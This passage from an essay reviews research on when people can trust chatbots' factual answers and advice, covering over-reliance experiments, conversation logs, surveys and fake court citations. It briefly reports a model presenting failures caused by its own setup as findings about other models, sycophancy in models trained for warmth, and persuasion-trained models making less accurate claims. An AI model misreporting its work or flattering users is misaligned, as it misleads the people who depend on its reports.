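The strict standard is more demanding than most decisions require. Someone choosing a film can act on a 98% chance that it lasts under two hours. But the standard fits the idea of a factual oracle, whose user treats the question as settled. Fricker finds the strict standard too demanding in some cases and proposes a revised version of reliabilism, so people may still be able to learn from a source that sometimes errs.

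Freiman and Miller also object that reliability has to be maintained. Standard time, for example, comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which tick at slightly different rates. Scientists compare the clocks, recalibrate the ones that drift and occasionally adjust the weights. A good record is evidence of future reliability only if someone keeps doing this kind of work. A model's stored facts stay fixed while the world changes, and a search assistant depends on other people to keep the pages it searches current.

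Vallor and Wu object on moral grounds. A hospital or welfare office that acts on a system's output may owe the people affected more than a good success rate, such as a human process for catching and correcting mistakes. The objection matters a great deal for institutions but very little for someone looking up a date.

### Where models differ from people

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson who can't judge the subject could choose between two experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (such as credentials), signs of self-interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

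Much of this advice works poorly for models. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

A person who passes a difficult exam can usually do many easier tasks in the same field. A model's success on a test is a poorer guide to what it will do next. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, but in Epoch AI's tests it presented failures caused by its own setup as a finding about other models. Few physicists who could solve those calculations would do that. A model's test score is therefore evidence mainly about tasks that closely resemble the test.

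Fluency is another poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may show only that an expert has practised debating. Still, people who don't know something often hesitate, go vague or change the subject, whereas a model can describe an event that never happened as fluently as one that did. Fricker reviews experiments in which people were bad at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether the speaker was lying, but she argues that people probably do better in everyday life because they know something about who is speaking and why. Chat users have little of that background when they read a model's answer.

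The phrasing of a factual question can matter a lot with a model, though it usually matters little with a knowledgeable person. In the Oxford trial, two participants described a brain haemorrhage in similar terms and received opposite advice. Human answers also depend on wording, especially in surveys and in court. But a patient can reasonably expect a doctor who recognises a condition from one description to recognise it from a slightly different one.

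Agreement between sources helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose two sources each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the sources are independent and agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=\frac{0.64}{0.68}\approx 94\%$$

If one source has an 80% chance of being right and a second merely repeats it, the chance stays at 80%. Goldman makes this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that the number of followers makes no difference. Chatbots learn from overlapping text and share some errors, but disagreement between them still reveals some mistakes. Asking a second chatbot therefore helps, though less than asking a second independent expert.

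A model's error can also reach far more people than a person's. Suppose a million people ask the same question. If each asks a different informant and 5% of the informants are wrong, about 50,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that always gives the same answer and has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 2% chance that all million are misled. The model misleads 20,000 people on average, so it is the better source for each of them. But when it is wrong, none of them can learn the right answer from someone else who asked. Marchal and colleagues warn of such "monocultures", in which most people rely on systems with similar training data and goals. Centralisation also has the advantage that a developer can fix the error for everyone at once.

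### Asking for a fact and asking what to do

An informant supplies a fact, and an adviser recommends an action. To recommend well, an adviser needs relevant facts and also has to know the asker's situation and share the asker's aims, at least for the length of the conversation. Suppose a model has the general facts right 98% of the time, has all the personal details it needs 80% of the time, and weighs the possible outcomes as the asker would 90% of the time. If these are independent and good advice needs all three, the chance of good advice is

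$$0.98\times 0.80\times 0.90\approx 71\%$$

These invented numbers illustrate how a model can be an excellent informant and a mediocre adviser on the same subject. Better factual knowledge could raise the total by at most two percentage points, while having the model ask the user a few questions could raise it much more.

A human adviser has to meet the same conditions and often fails. A doctor may know a patient's history but have only ten minutes, and a financial salesperson on commission may know what the client wants but sell something else. Professional duties and long acquaintance reduce these problems but don't remove them. A chatbot has neither unless its developer provides a substitute, such as memory of earlier conversations.

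Even a well-meaning adviser has difficulty sharing the asker's aims, because people have several aims at once. Marchal and colleagues give the example of a user whose wish to satisfy their curiosity quickly could hinder their deeper understanding of the topic in the long run. Being pleasant to talk to can also conflict with being right. Marchal and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to be warm and empathetic became less reliable and more sycophantic.

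Philosophers also disagree about whether laypeople should let an expert's word replace their own reasons or weigh it alongside them. Replacement makes sense for a historical date, because most people have no reasons of their own to weigh. But someone deciding whether to take a job has information that a language model doesn't, such as how the interview with her future manager felt. She would be foolish to let the model's recommendation replace that knowledge, however accurate the model is about the industry.

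The extra conditions explain much of why narrow answers usually deserve more trust than advice, but some advice can be safer than a narrow answer. When advice is the same for nearly everyone, a model may have seen it thousands of times, whereas it may have to guess the answer to a narrow question about an obscure date.

| | Nearly the same answer for everyone | Answer depends on the asker |
|---|---|---|
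| Well documented | Should I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bath? | Should I rent or buy a home? |
| Poorly documented | When was a certain minor 19th-century painter born? | Can I take this rarely prescribed drug with my other medicines? |

The bleach question asks for advice, but a model can answer it correctly with almost no information about the person (no, because the mixture gives off toxic gas). The painter's birthday is a lookup question, but a model is much more likely to get it wrong. How well documented the matter is and how much the answer depends on the asker are therefore better guides to reliability than the narrowness of the question alone.

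### Rival comparisons

Some researchers reject the comparison with a human informant. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, consulting a model is more like using a library than asking a person.

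Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examined the idea that language models are like libraries in 2024. They answered the objection that models write new sentences by arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. They found it harder to account for cases where a model makes up a name and uses it to refer to something new. These cases would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions, which libraries don't have.

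The comparison with a library has a more serious weakness for someone who wants to know whether an answer is true, because a library records who wrote what and a language model may not. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training on text preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source or its exact words. This would help explain how a model can summarise a scholarly debate well and then invent a reference. The comparison fits a search assistant better, because its user can open the source page.

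Comparing a model with an instrument such as a thermometer usefully draws attention to how well it has performed in tests. But a thermometer's scale shows the range of temperatures it can measure, whereas a chatbot accepts almost any question, so its users have to work out for themselves which ones it can answer reliably.

In their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater compare ChatGPT to a bullshitter, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of someone who is indifferent to whether what they say is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT fits this description because its designers built it to produce convincing text, and that its true and false statements therefore come from the same process.

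A correct answer and a hallucination can come from the same process, and sycophancy looks a lot like bullshit, in the sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. But a source can be indifferent to truth and still reliable, as a thermometer is. Developers also now train models for accuracy, which makes "bullshit" a less apt description than it was for the first versions of ChatGPT. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* attributes to Ruyant (2026) the related view that chatbots' outputs are props in a game of make-believe, so a sentence can be a correct move in the game and false about the world. This is a good warning about fluent text, but it gives users no way to tell which sentences are true.

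Marchal and colleagues, all at Google, consider future systems that act more like independent researchers or journalists. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as acquiring knowledge without sustained human input, and that shapes what people and other systems come to know. This definition is based on what a system does, so they can avoid the question of whether it has beliefs.

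They propose three conditions for trusting such an agent. It must have demonstrated competence in the field, which includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping its knowledge consistent as the world changes. If it learns of a new pope, for example, it should also update its answers about the Church's likely positions. Its claims must also be falsifiable, meaning that people must be able to see the evidence behind a conclusion and what would show it to be wrong. Finally, it must reliably behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by avoiding false statements, being open about the limits of its knowledge and revising its views when the evidence changes.

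These conditions overlap with those in premise 1, but falsifiability partly replaces accountability, because a user who has nobody to blame for a wrong answer can still catch it before acting. Marchal and colleagues concede that current models' explanations can be plausible without accurately describing how the models reached their conclusions. They also argue that a system's trustworthiness depends partly on its surroundings, just as human experts' trustworthiness depends partly on peer review and penalties for dishonesty.

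A link to a page that contains the answer may be enough to make a reply to a lookup question falsifiable. Advice needs more, because the user may have left out the fact that matters most. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent could state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For example, a reply that recommends ibuprofen for a headache could add that the advice doesn't apply in late pregnancy or to someone with kidney disease. A user who hadn't mentioned her kidney disease would then know that the advice didn't apply to her.

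## Experiments on how people rely on answers

A chatbot can state when its advice doesn't apply, but this helps only users who read the warning and act on it. To study how people use answers, researchers show them a model's responses, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept. Participants accept many of the wrong answers and reject some right ones.

### What people infer from an answer

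A model's word probabilities partly indicate whether its answer is right, but a reader normally sees only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and usually its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered short trivia questions.

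The researchers then calculated calibration error and AUROC twice, once for the model's own confidence and once for people's estimates. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between the two:

$$\text{calibration gap}=\text{error}_{\text{people}}-\text{error}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{model}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{people}}$$

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
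|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were both 0.16 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only about 0.02, but the discrimination gap was 0.19, the largest of the three models. Given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o mini, people would be more confident in the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

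The calibration gap probably exaggerates how much people overrate models in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered all levels of model confidence about evenly, so low-confidence answers were much more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because AUROC doesn't depend on whether people's estimates are too high overall.

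In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long ones and 24 to 34 for the short ones. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version.

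The answers in this experiment also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. People's confidence followed the wording. To estimate the effect of a chatbot that expressed its confidence accurately, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. They had chosen the cut-offs between the three wordings to give good results on the same data, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it should. For GPT-3.5, however, the average result across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations.

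Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. They were better able to tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they rarely knew the right answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning of doubt is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up.

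Making a model sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to explain why it was unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

### Phrases that express doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Half of its answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The table shows how often each group's final answers were right.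 The columns come from separate statistical models, so the overall figures aren't exact averages of the other two columns.

| Group | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| No assistant | 78% | 65% | 74% |

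First-person hedges clearly raised participants' overall accuracy, but the gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. Neither hedged group did better than people without the assistant, 93% of whom said they had searched the internet, compared with only 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. The assistant had largely replaced a search that would have worked better, but it got half its answers wrong, which few real assistants do.

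The hedges helped even though they contained no information, since the researchers had attached them equally often to right and wrong answers. They made people more suspicious of everything, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the assistant was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, hedging all its answers would change their accuracy by

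$$0.9\times(-11.7)+0.1\times 15.2\approx -9\text{ points}$$

Hedging would help as much as it hurts if the assistant were right about 57% of the time. A good assistant therefore has to hedge selectively, which requires some ability to identify doubtful answers.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges. People who saw them were less willing to use the assistant again, scoring 2.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3 for those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect.

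People also interpret hedges differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. When the opening expressed certainty, they relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

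GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, so the extra hedging gave Japanese users no net protection.

The researchers estimated the risk of over-reliance by combining these results with a separate test of the models:

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{person relies}\mid\text{certain wording})\times P(\text{answer is wrong}\mid\text{certain wording})$$

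For GPT-4o in Japanese, this risk is 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12%. Across the four languages, the risk averaged nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The calculation uses the same reliance rates for both models, so the difference comes entirely from how often each was wrong.

Participants in the study never saw the answers, so none of them accepted a wrong one. The two rates also come from different sets of questions, as the models' errors were on translated exam questions. Multiplying the rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. If people can spot some errors once they see the full answer, the true risk is lower.

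### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers and increasingly add links. To separate the effects of the two, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) showed 308 people prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

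| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When a wrong answer had both, the explanation cancelled most of the links' effect.

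People can agree with a model without relying on it, because they may reach the same answer on their own. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants would have given Theta's wrong answer without seeing it. This is also why participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when Theta gave no support for either. In the medical experiment, people who never saw the assistant's answers gave the same answers 58% of the time.

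The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on outside the experiment.

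Some explanations contradicted the answer they came with. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83% when it didn't. Only three questions had these contradictions, and Kim and colleagues had not assigned the contradictions at random, so part of the gap may come from the questions. Even so, 70% is high, because readers could have refuted these answers with a single division.

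People may also mistake a model's explanation for a description of how it reached its answer. Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them understood at least some of its explanations this way. The explanations were further text in support of the answer, which a model can write whether the answer is true or false. The observed participants clicked on sources more often than those in the online experiment (64% compared with 26%), so checking rates in one setting don't reliably predict those in another.

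### Using a model instead of a search engine

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 90 people to use either a search tool based on GPT-3.5 or a conventional search engine that returned links. Participants had to choose delivery vehicles for an imaginary business by finding, in each of five pairs of cars, the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

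People using the model finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries and enjoyed the experience more. When the model's information was reliable, they chose about as accurately as the other group. The researchers included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth pair because the model tended to mix up its cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. Participants relied too much on the wrong figure. A search engine would have shown them several pages, making it easier to notice a disagreement between sources.

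In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used colours to mark the parts of the model's response that were more likely to be wrong. People then spotted errors much more often and made better decisions, while most other measures, such as speed, hardly changed. The colours reflected the model's confidence and marked particular figures, unlike the random hedges in the medical experiment. This is good evidence that a well-placed warning can reduce over-reliance without making people distrust the whole answer.

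Participants in the first experiment earned $4 however well they chose, and none of them had to buy the car. Most of the other experiments also had low stakes. Someone spending their own money would probably check more carefully, although a person in a hurry might not.

### When the assistant asks questions first

People in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots often left out symptoms that mattered. It seems sensible for a chatbot to ask for missing details before it gives advice, but its questions may also affect how carefully people read the advice. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before it responded.

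Each participant saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. A participant might tell the assistant they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant might then recommend a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
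| Accepted flawed responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions raised acceptance of sound and flawed responses by similar amounts, so people became less critical but no better at telling the two apart. Participants also reported that the assistant understood them better, though their general trust in it did not change. The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants who got questions accepted 60% of responses with flaws on those topics and 43% of responses with other flaws.

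Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because responses that came after the questions also matched people's preferences better. Zheng and colleagues therefore avoid calling it over-reliance. The better match doesn't explain the difference between topics, since both kinds of flawed response respected people's stated preferences.

The flaws were failures to follow the instructions, which participants could find by comparing the response with the instructions on the same screen. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a flaw of this kind, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a linked source. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because so few people noticed them. The main experiment's results may therefore understate how often people accept false statements.

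*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how people come to accept a chatbot's errors, which final answers don't show. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. They then checked how many of the falsehoods ended up in people's work.

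People who let more falsehoods through tended to skip reading the task at the start, copy whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's text. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and asked the chatbot about it, but accepted it anyway. Those who caught more errors read the task carefully, worked more independently after checking a reply, and edited what they pasted.

Liu and colleagues suggest that software could use these patterns to warn only the users who seem to need it. But the patterns are correlations. People who already know a subject may find it easier both to edit a reply and to notice its errors, so making other users edit more might not help them notice errors.

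### Right answers that people reject

People also lose out when they reject correct answers. Participants in the Theta experiment rejected between 20% and 33% of its correct answers, depending on what came with them. Some people treated missing support as a sign of error, and 29 of them wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. This suspicion is generally sensible, but it led them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

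Under-reliance costs more when the model is more reliable. Suppose that Theta had been right 90% of the time and that people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. With explanations and links, the share of their final answers that were right would be

$$0.9\times 79.9\%+0.1\times 23.1\%\approx 74\%$$

Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. With links alone, people would be right 69% of the time, even though that format gave the best results in the experiment, where half of Theta's answers were wrong. People would probably behave differently with a better model and less misleading questions. But the calculation shows that a design chosen because it reduced over-reliance in the laboratory could make people less accurate when they use a good model.

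Medical studies provide more realistic examples. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had suggested. In the diagnosis study that Bean and colleagues cite, the model did better alone than doctors did with its help, so the doctors also seem to have made little use of it.

Ibrahim and colleagues list several possible causes of under-reliance, including overestimating one's own ability, remembering a machine's past errors and not understanding how it works. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the tendency to avoid accurate algorithms "algorithm aversion". Experiments in which half of the answers are wrong may encourage this aversion, because a participant who notices two or three errors within 15 minutes has good reason to doubt the rest.

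Someone who has used a current chatbot for months may have noticed very few errors and stopped looking for them. Short experiments with answers from 2023 and 2024 can't show how often this happens. They are better evidence of which features of an answer affect people's judgement than of how many wrong answers people accept in daily life.

### Persuasion

None of the experiments above instructed the model to change anyone's mind. A model with that instruction poses a separate risk, because a convincing argument can be false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and then checked the accuracy of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%.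 The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Much of the models' persuasive power came from supplying a lot of information. A user may reasonably take a detailed answer as a sign of knowledge, just as participants had more confidence in longer explanations. This research suggests that detail is a particularly poor sign of accuracy when someone has set up the model to persuade.

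## Conversation logs, surveys and court records

In most laboratory experiments, researchers choose the questions and have the assistant give wrong answers far more often than a real one would. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems, but they rarely show whether an answer was right or what the person did with it.

### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 real conversations in English. Each exchange is a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations come from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to their release, and the study used those up to July 2025.

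A language model labelled the users' messages. A message was "checking" if the user asked for a source, reasons or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", "challenging" if the user called the answer wrong or proposed a different one, and "accepting" if the user carried on without expressing doubt. About a quarter of the messages did not respond to any checkable claim or recommendation, so Biswas and Lin excluded them.

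Users checked or challenged an estimated 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 answers. A person who reviewed samples of the labels agreed with about 90% of the "checking" and "challenging" labels but only 81% of the "accepting" ones. Depending on what the mislabelled messages were, the true share could be between about 26% and 40%.

Users let most answers pass without comment, but they may not have relied on them, since the logs don't record whether someone looked up the claim in another window. Biswas and Lin also didn't assess whether the answers were right, so an accepted answer may reflect either over-reliance or sensible trust. The checks that do appear in the logs are often weak, because "Are you sure?" sends the question back to the same model and can make it change a right answer.

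The sample also leaves out every answer that got no reply. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, reads the answer and closes the window is missing from it, although this is how people use a factual oracle. People may also be more likely to share a conversation publicly if the chatbot made an amusing mistake, which would raise the proportion of challenges.

### What prompts users to check or object

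Biswas and Lin looked for features of an answer that made a check or a challenge more likely relative to acceptance. They adjusted for topic, answer length, model and how far the conversation had gone. In the table, a value of 1.10 means that if users made 10 checks for every 100 acceptances without the feature, they would make 11 with it.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
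| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Mentions research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggests verifying the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Includes a web address (looser adjustment for the model) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Declines part or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Refusals had the strongest association with challenges from users. In conversations that began with a search for information, users were about 17 percentage points more likely to challenge the chatbot after a refusal. They seem to object more readily when a chatbot withholds an answer than when it gives a doubtful one.

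Expressions of uncertainty made little difference, whereas hedges clearly changed people's decisions in the medical experiment. This may be partly because the software counted any hedge, including phrases such as "may be" that are common in ordinary prose. In a check of about 20 flagged answers, a reviewer agreed that 72% expressed uncertainty. The result for web addresses is also hard to interpret, because a chatbot is more likely to supply a link to someone who has already asked for evidence.

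Together, the eleven features that Biswas and Lin measured predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). The topic, the purpose of the first message and the position in the conversation predicted it a little better (0.59). The amount of doubt also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five usable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), probably because users can see immediately that an answer is wrong when a program doesn't run.

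In WildChat, users questioned 20% of answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 35% from one version of GPT-4o, a later and more capable model. This suggests that how often users question a model's answers is a poor measure of how often it errs. It doesn't show that better answers cause more doubt, because the two models had different users and tasks.

Users may scrutinize work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares Claude conversations that produced an "artifact", such as a document or a program, with those that didn't. Users who wanted an artifact gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. The sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, of which 12.3% produced artifacts, according to The Decoder. The differences are small, and users can test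 a program or proofread a document outside the chat.

### Opening the sources

Nearly a third of the answers that Biswas and Lin studied mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is smaller, because the exported records omit some of the links that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, which is built around cited sources, contained a web address.

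Neither collection records clicks. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, measured something similar in March 2025, when it tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and some people will have used the ordinary results below the summary. Still, a link that almost nobody opens protects users mostly in indirect ways, for example if it makes the developer more careful.

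### Facts and advice in ordinary use

People ask ChatGPT for guidance at least as often as for information. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Search Engine Journal reports that practical guidance made up about 29% of use, while information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% in a year. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 24% would be roughly 600 million requests for information.

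The researchers also separated messages that ask for information or help with a decision from those that ask ChatGPT to produce something. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the first group at 49% of messages overall, and *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a blog post by one of the researchers, puts it at 52% by July 2025. The data cover only consumer accounts. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in 2026.

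A large share of real use therefore falls outside the lookup questions that accuracy benchmarks test. The categories only roughly match the distinction between lookup and open-ended questions. Guidance includes how-to instructions that are the same for everyone, and the answer to a request for information may depend on where the user lives.

### What people say about use and trust

Surveys reach people who never share their conversations. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Of all adults, 42% used chatbots to search for information and 20% got medical advice from them, or about six in seven and two in five chatbot users. People can also rely on a model without using a chatbot, and 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results.

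Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and older. These figures count anyone who ever uses it, for any purpose, so they don't show which age group relies on it more for facts or advice.

Stated trust is lukewarm. In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 US adults, 5% had a lot of trust in information from AI and 45% had some, as NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) sets out. Trust rose steeply with use:

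| Personal use of AI | Some or a lot of trust |
|---|---|
| Daily | 80% |
| Weekly | 73% |
| Occasional | 56% |
| Never | 20% |

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but it could equally be that people who distrust AI don't use it. The poll had no question about whether people check answers, so it can't show whether the 80% of daily users who trust AI are careless or have learned which answers to trust. A person with "some" trust might reasonably look up every drug dose and accept every film title.

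Answers about political use depend heavily on the question. Three 2026 surveys of US adults before the midterm elections produced very different figures:

- In March, about 44% said they used chatbots at least sometimes to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*.
- In September, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an account of an AP-NORC poll.
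- In October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, as Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

Use did not necessarily fall between March and October, because the polling organisations asked different questions and used different samples. The first question covered politics in general, the second included planned use, and the third covered only current use for one election.

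Attitudes can differ from behaviour too. About 37% of people in the Verasight survey would be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, but only 10% in the AP-NORC poll had used or planned to use AI to decide their vote. Another 12% had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote. This is a small share of the electorate, but missing a deadline harms a voter more than reading a poorly chosen word in a candidate's profile.

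About 24% of Verasight's respondents used a chatbot to fact-check things they had seen online or heard from someone. Whether this makes them better informed depends on how accurate the chatbot is on disputed claims, which a survey can't measure.

### Invented citations in court

The best-documented examples of people wrongly trusting a language model are court filings that cite cases the model made up. Opposing lawyers can easily check whether a cited case exists, and they have good reason to. When they can't find it, a judge often describes what happened in a public ruling.

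Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions on the list in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the list had 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Between those dates, it grew by an average of about five decisions a day.

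The count can't show how often such reliance goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Let $U$ be the number of filings prepared with AI, $h$ the share in which a model invents something, $c$ the share of those that the filer catches and corrects, and $d$ the share of the rest that a court notices and that reaches the list. Then

$$\text{listed cases}=U\times h\times(1-c)\times d$$

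If the number of filings involving AI tripled and the share in which models invented citations halved, the list would still grow by 50%. Judges who know about the problem also look harder, which raises $d$. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes the list as crowd-sourced, so some of the growth may come from the way it is compiled.

### From prompt to sanction

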